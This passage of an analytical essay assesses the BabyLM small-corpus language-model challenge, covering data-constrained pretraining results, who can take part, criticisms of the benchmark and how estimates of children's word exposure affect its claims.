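The engineering argument depends on three claims: that text is becoming scarce relative to computing power, that small experiments are cheap, and that methods which work on a small corpus also work on a large one.

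The first claim has good support. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by 3 percent a year while the computing used for pretraining grows fourfold. At those rates, computing would grow about 1,000-fold in five years and text by only 16 percent.

They asked how best to train a model when text is limited and computing is not. Their main experiments used 200 million tokens of web text, or about 156 million words at 0.78 words per token, which is not far above BabyLM's limit. The usual approaches, making more passes over the text or using a bigger model, eventually made predictions worse because the models fitted the training text too closely. Two changes helped:

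- **Stronger weight decay:** This setting pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training, which discourages memorising. The best value for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With it, bigger models kept improving, and the best number of passes was 8 to 16.
- **Ensembles:** Kim and colleagues trained several models on the same text, with different random starting points and text orders, and averaged their predictions. Three models with 300 million parameters each did better than their estimate for a single model of unlimited size.

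They estimate that the usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the results of both changes with unlimited computing. This figure extrapolates fitted curves well beyond the models they trained, so it is probably not accurate to two decimal places. The practical results are more convincing. They trained a single small model to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83 percent of the ensemble's benefit. When they continued training existing models on mathematical text, an ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens did better than the ordinary method with 73 billion.

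These results support the claim that lessons from a small corpus can carry over to a larger one, at least when text is the scarce resource. Those lessons may not carry over when text is plentiful. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) studies an extra stage of training before ordinary pretraining, and tests it with limited text, with ample text, and with more text than is usual for the model's size. According to the paper, earlier work on the method had not explicitly compared these conditions. The paper also cites a finding that repeating a corpus up to four times is almost as good as having new text, but that the benefit of further repetition falls quickly.

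Limited-data pretraining is an active field outside the BabyLM contest. Kim and colleagues' study was not an entry, and neither were *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) and *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which both cite it. This suggests that BabyLM addresses a problem that matters to other developers, but it also means that progress on that problem doesn't depend on BabyLM.

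There is much less evidence that BabyLM's own methods have helped large models. Ideas have more often moved from large models to BabyLM. LTG-BERT combined four changes to the transformer from earlier papers. GPT-BERT combined next-word prediction with gap-filling, and *GPT or BERT* (2024) acknowledges predecessors including T5, GLM and UL2. GPT-BERT's way of shifting predictions by one position came from work on adapting existing next-word models. GPT-BERT added a simpler way to combine the two objectives, which needed no change to the network.

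Wilcox and colleagues list the first contest's concrete outcomes as a public corpus, a set of small models and advice for training at small scale. They don't mention any large model that has adopted a winning method. But the advice is already useful for languages and specialised subjects with little text, because developers there have no large corpus to train on.

People can also credit the wrong feature of a contest's winning model. ELC-BERT might have won in 2023 because of its new way of combining layers or because of its hundreds of passes over the text. To find out, Wilcox and colleagues retrained ELC-BERT and LTG-BERT with only 20 passes and compared them with McGill-BERT, the best Strict entry with a different design.

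| Model | BLiMP | Supplement | GLUE | MSGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELC-BERT, more than 450 passes | 85 | 77 | 78 | 0.47 |
| ELC-BERT, 20 passes | 83 | 67 | 75 | 0.25 |
| LTG-BERT, 20 passes | 83 | 68 | 76 | 0.19 |
| McGill-BERT | 84 | 71 | 72 | 0.25 |

With 20 passes, ELC-BERT was no better overall than LTG-BERT and no longer clearly ahead of McGill-BERT. A developer who had copied the new way of combining layers would have missed what made the model win. But the follow-up also shows a benefit of small budgets, since a university group could afford to repeat the winning experiment and find out why it worked.

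### Who can take part

Wilcox and colleagues say that large training projects cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. They argue that this cost limits the research to big companies and makes even those companies cautious, because few will spend that much on an idea that will probably fail. The researchers ran their own follow-up experiments on only four graphics processors.

Small corpora are also easier to inspect and change. The Pile's creators estimated that this well-known open corpus was 97 percent English but couldn't reliably identify its other languages. BabyLM's corpus is small enough that Trhlik and colleagues could clean it in two ways and train a new model on each version.

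The contest has attracted university teams every year, so the access argument holds for entry, but it is less clear that all teams compete on equal terms. Choshen and colleagues admit that, even with the limit on repetition, well-funded groups can afford more trial runs and more searches for good settings. They argue that this spending at least produces recipes that poorer groups can reproduce the following year.

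The rules limit how many words a model is trained on, but not its number of parameters or its training settings. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a team with more computing power could get better results by training a larger model on the same words, provided it also found the right weight decay.

The 2026 leader had an unusual advantage of this kind. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* describes three long stages of research by Qiushi Engine, the automated system that developed the leading entry. Few university groups could do that much research by hand. Still, the entry led the best outside entry by only 0.45 points, so other teams could still compete.

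### Objections to the benchmark as a whole

Critics often call the 100-million-word limit arbitrary. Wilcox and colleagues justify it as the most a child hears by age 12, when her grammar is adult-like in many respects. They mainly want to keep models from seeing thousands of times more sentences than a person does, and any limit near 100 million words prevents that. A fixed limit also lets researchers compare methods fairly, whatever its value. But these arguments don't support the claim that a model learned a particular rule from as much language as a four-year-old has heard. Yang and colleagues' corpora of 10, 30 and 50 million words are more useful for testing that.

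Another objection is that the tests compare models with adults. Bazin and colleagues reply that children process grammar much as adults do by age five, when they have heard about 50 million words. (At the Denver average, they would have heard 23 million.) This reply is reasonable for basic grammar. It is weaker for GLUE, because few five-year-olds could attempt its questions about written passages, and for grammar tests full of words that children rarely hear.

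The tests may also overstate the models' abilities. Wilcox and colleagues warn against concluding from the 2023 scores that ELC-BERT is as capable as Llama 2. The text that BabyLM models generate is often repetitive and sometimes nonsensical, and the models follow instructions poorly. Tests in which a model chooses between two sentences do not reveal these weaknesses.

Critics are partly right that the scores reward tuning, and the organisers largely concede this. McGill-BERT did well mainly because of changes to its settings, such as training on single sentences and shorter stretches of text. Most of the winners' improvements have no clear connection to theories of how people learn. In 2023, only seven teams tried the optional test that compared models' word learning with children's, although similar measures now count towards the overall score.

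To limit tuning to the benchmark, the organisers, among other remedies, announce some tests too late for entrants to tune their models to them. But the leading models scored close to chance on Global PIQA, the late test in 2026, so those scores are little evidence of whether tuning had inflated the other results. Neighbouring entries on the leaderboard were as little as 0.01 points apart, so its exact order means very little.

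Wilcox and colleagues think it is too pessimistic to conclude that cognitive science has nothing to offer small models. Developers have spent years optimising software for transformers, so a new design based on human learning starts at a disadvantage. They suggest a separate track where such designs wouldn't have to compete with transformers. They also hope that researchers will study the internal workings of the successful models to find out why they learn efficiently and whether people might learn in a similar way. Until that happens, the contest is more useful for finding efficient models than for explaining how children learn so efficiently.

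### If the true count is 30 or 150 million

How much an error in the word count matters depends on the argument. The table shows how many words a child would have heard by the age at which experiments detect each of the four contested rules, assuming a constant yearly rate and a total of 30 or 150 million words by age 12.

| | 30 million by age 12 | Denver average | 150 million by age 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
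| Some limits on question words (3 years) | 7.5 million | 14 million | 38 million |
| "Wanna" (3 years 11 months) | 10 million | 18 million | 49 million |
| Yes/no questions (4 years 7 months) | 11 million | 21 million | 57 million |
| Reflexives (about 6 years) | 15 million | 28 million | 75 million |
| BabyLM's 100 million words, as a multiple of the total at age 12 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 0.7 |

If children hear only 30 million words, a success in the 100-million-word track would be almost no evidence of what they can learn from their input, because the model would have had more than three times as much. Successes with 10 million words would still be useful evidence for most purposes. GPT-BERT's score of 81 on BLiMP, for example, came from a corpus only a third the size of the child's total, although the model read it several times and much of it was edited text. Failures would be stronger evidence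 than before. The models that still hadn't learned the yes/no rule after 50 million words would have had more than four times as much text as a child needs to learn it.

If a twelve-year-old has heard 150 million words, a model trained on 100 million would have had less language than the child, so its successes would be stronger evidence. The failure on yes/no questions would be somewhat weaker evidence, since 50 million words would be slightly less than a child hears before she shows knowledge of the rule. Even then, 100 million words would be more than a child has heard when she learns any of the four rules.

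For claims that a rule is learnable, the lower figure is safer even if the average turns out to be high. Children in the quietest Denver homes probably hear about 22 million words by age 12, and they learn English grammar too. An explanation that requires 100 million words would not account for them.

The engineering and access arguments hold at either figure. Neither the cost of training on 100 million words nor whether a method carries over to larger corpora depends on how much children hear. The organisers could keep the limit for those purposes and stop calling it human-sized.
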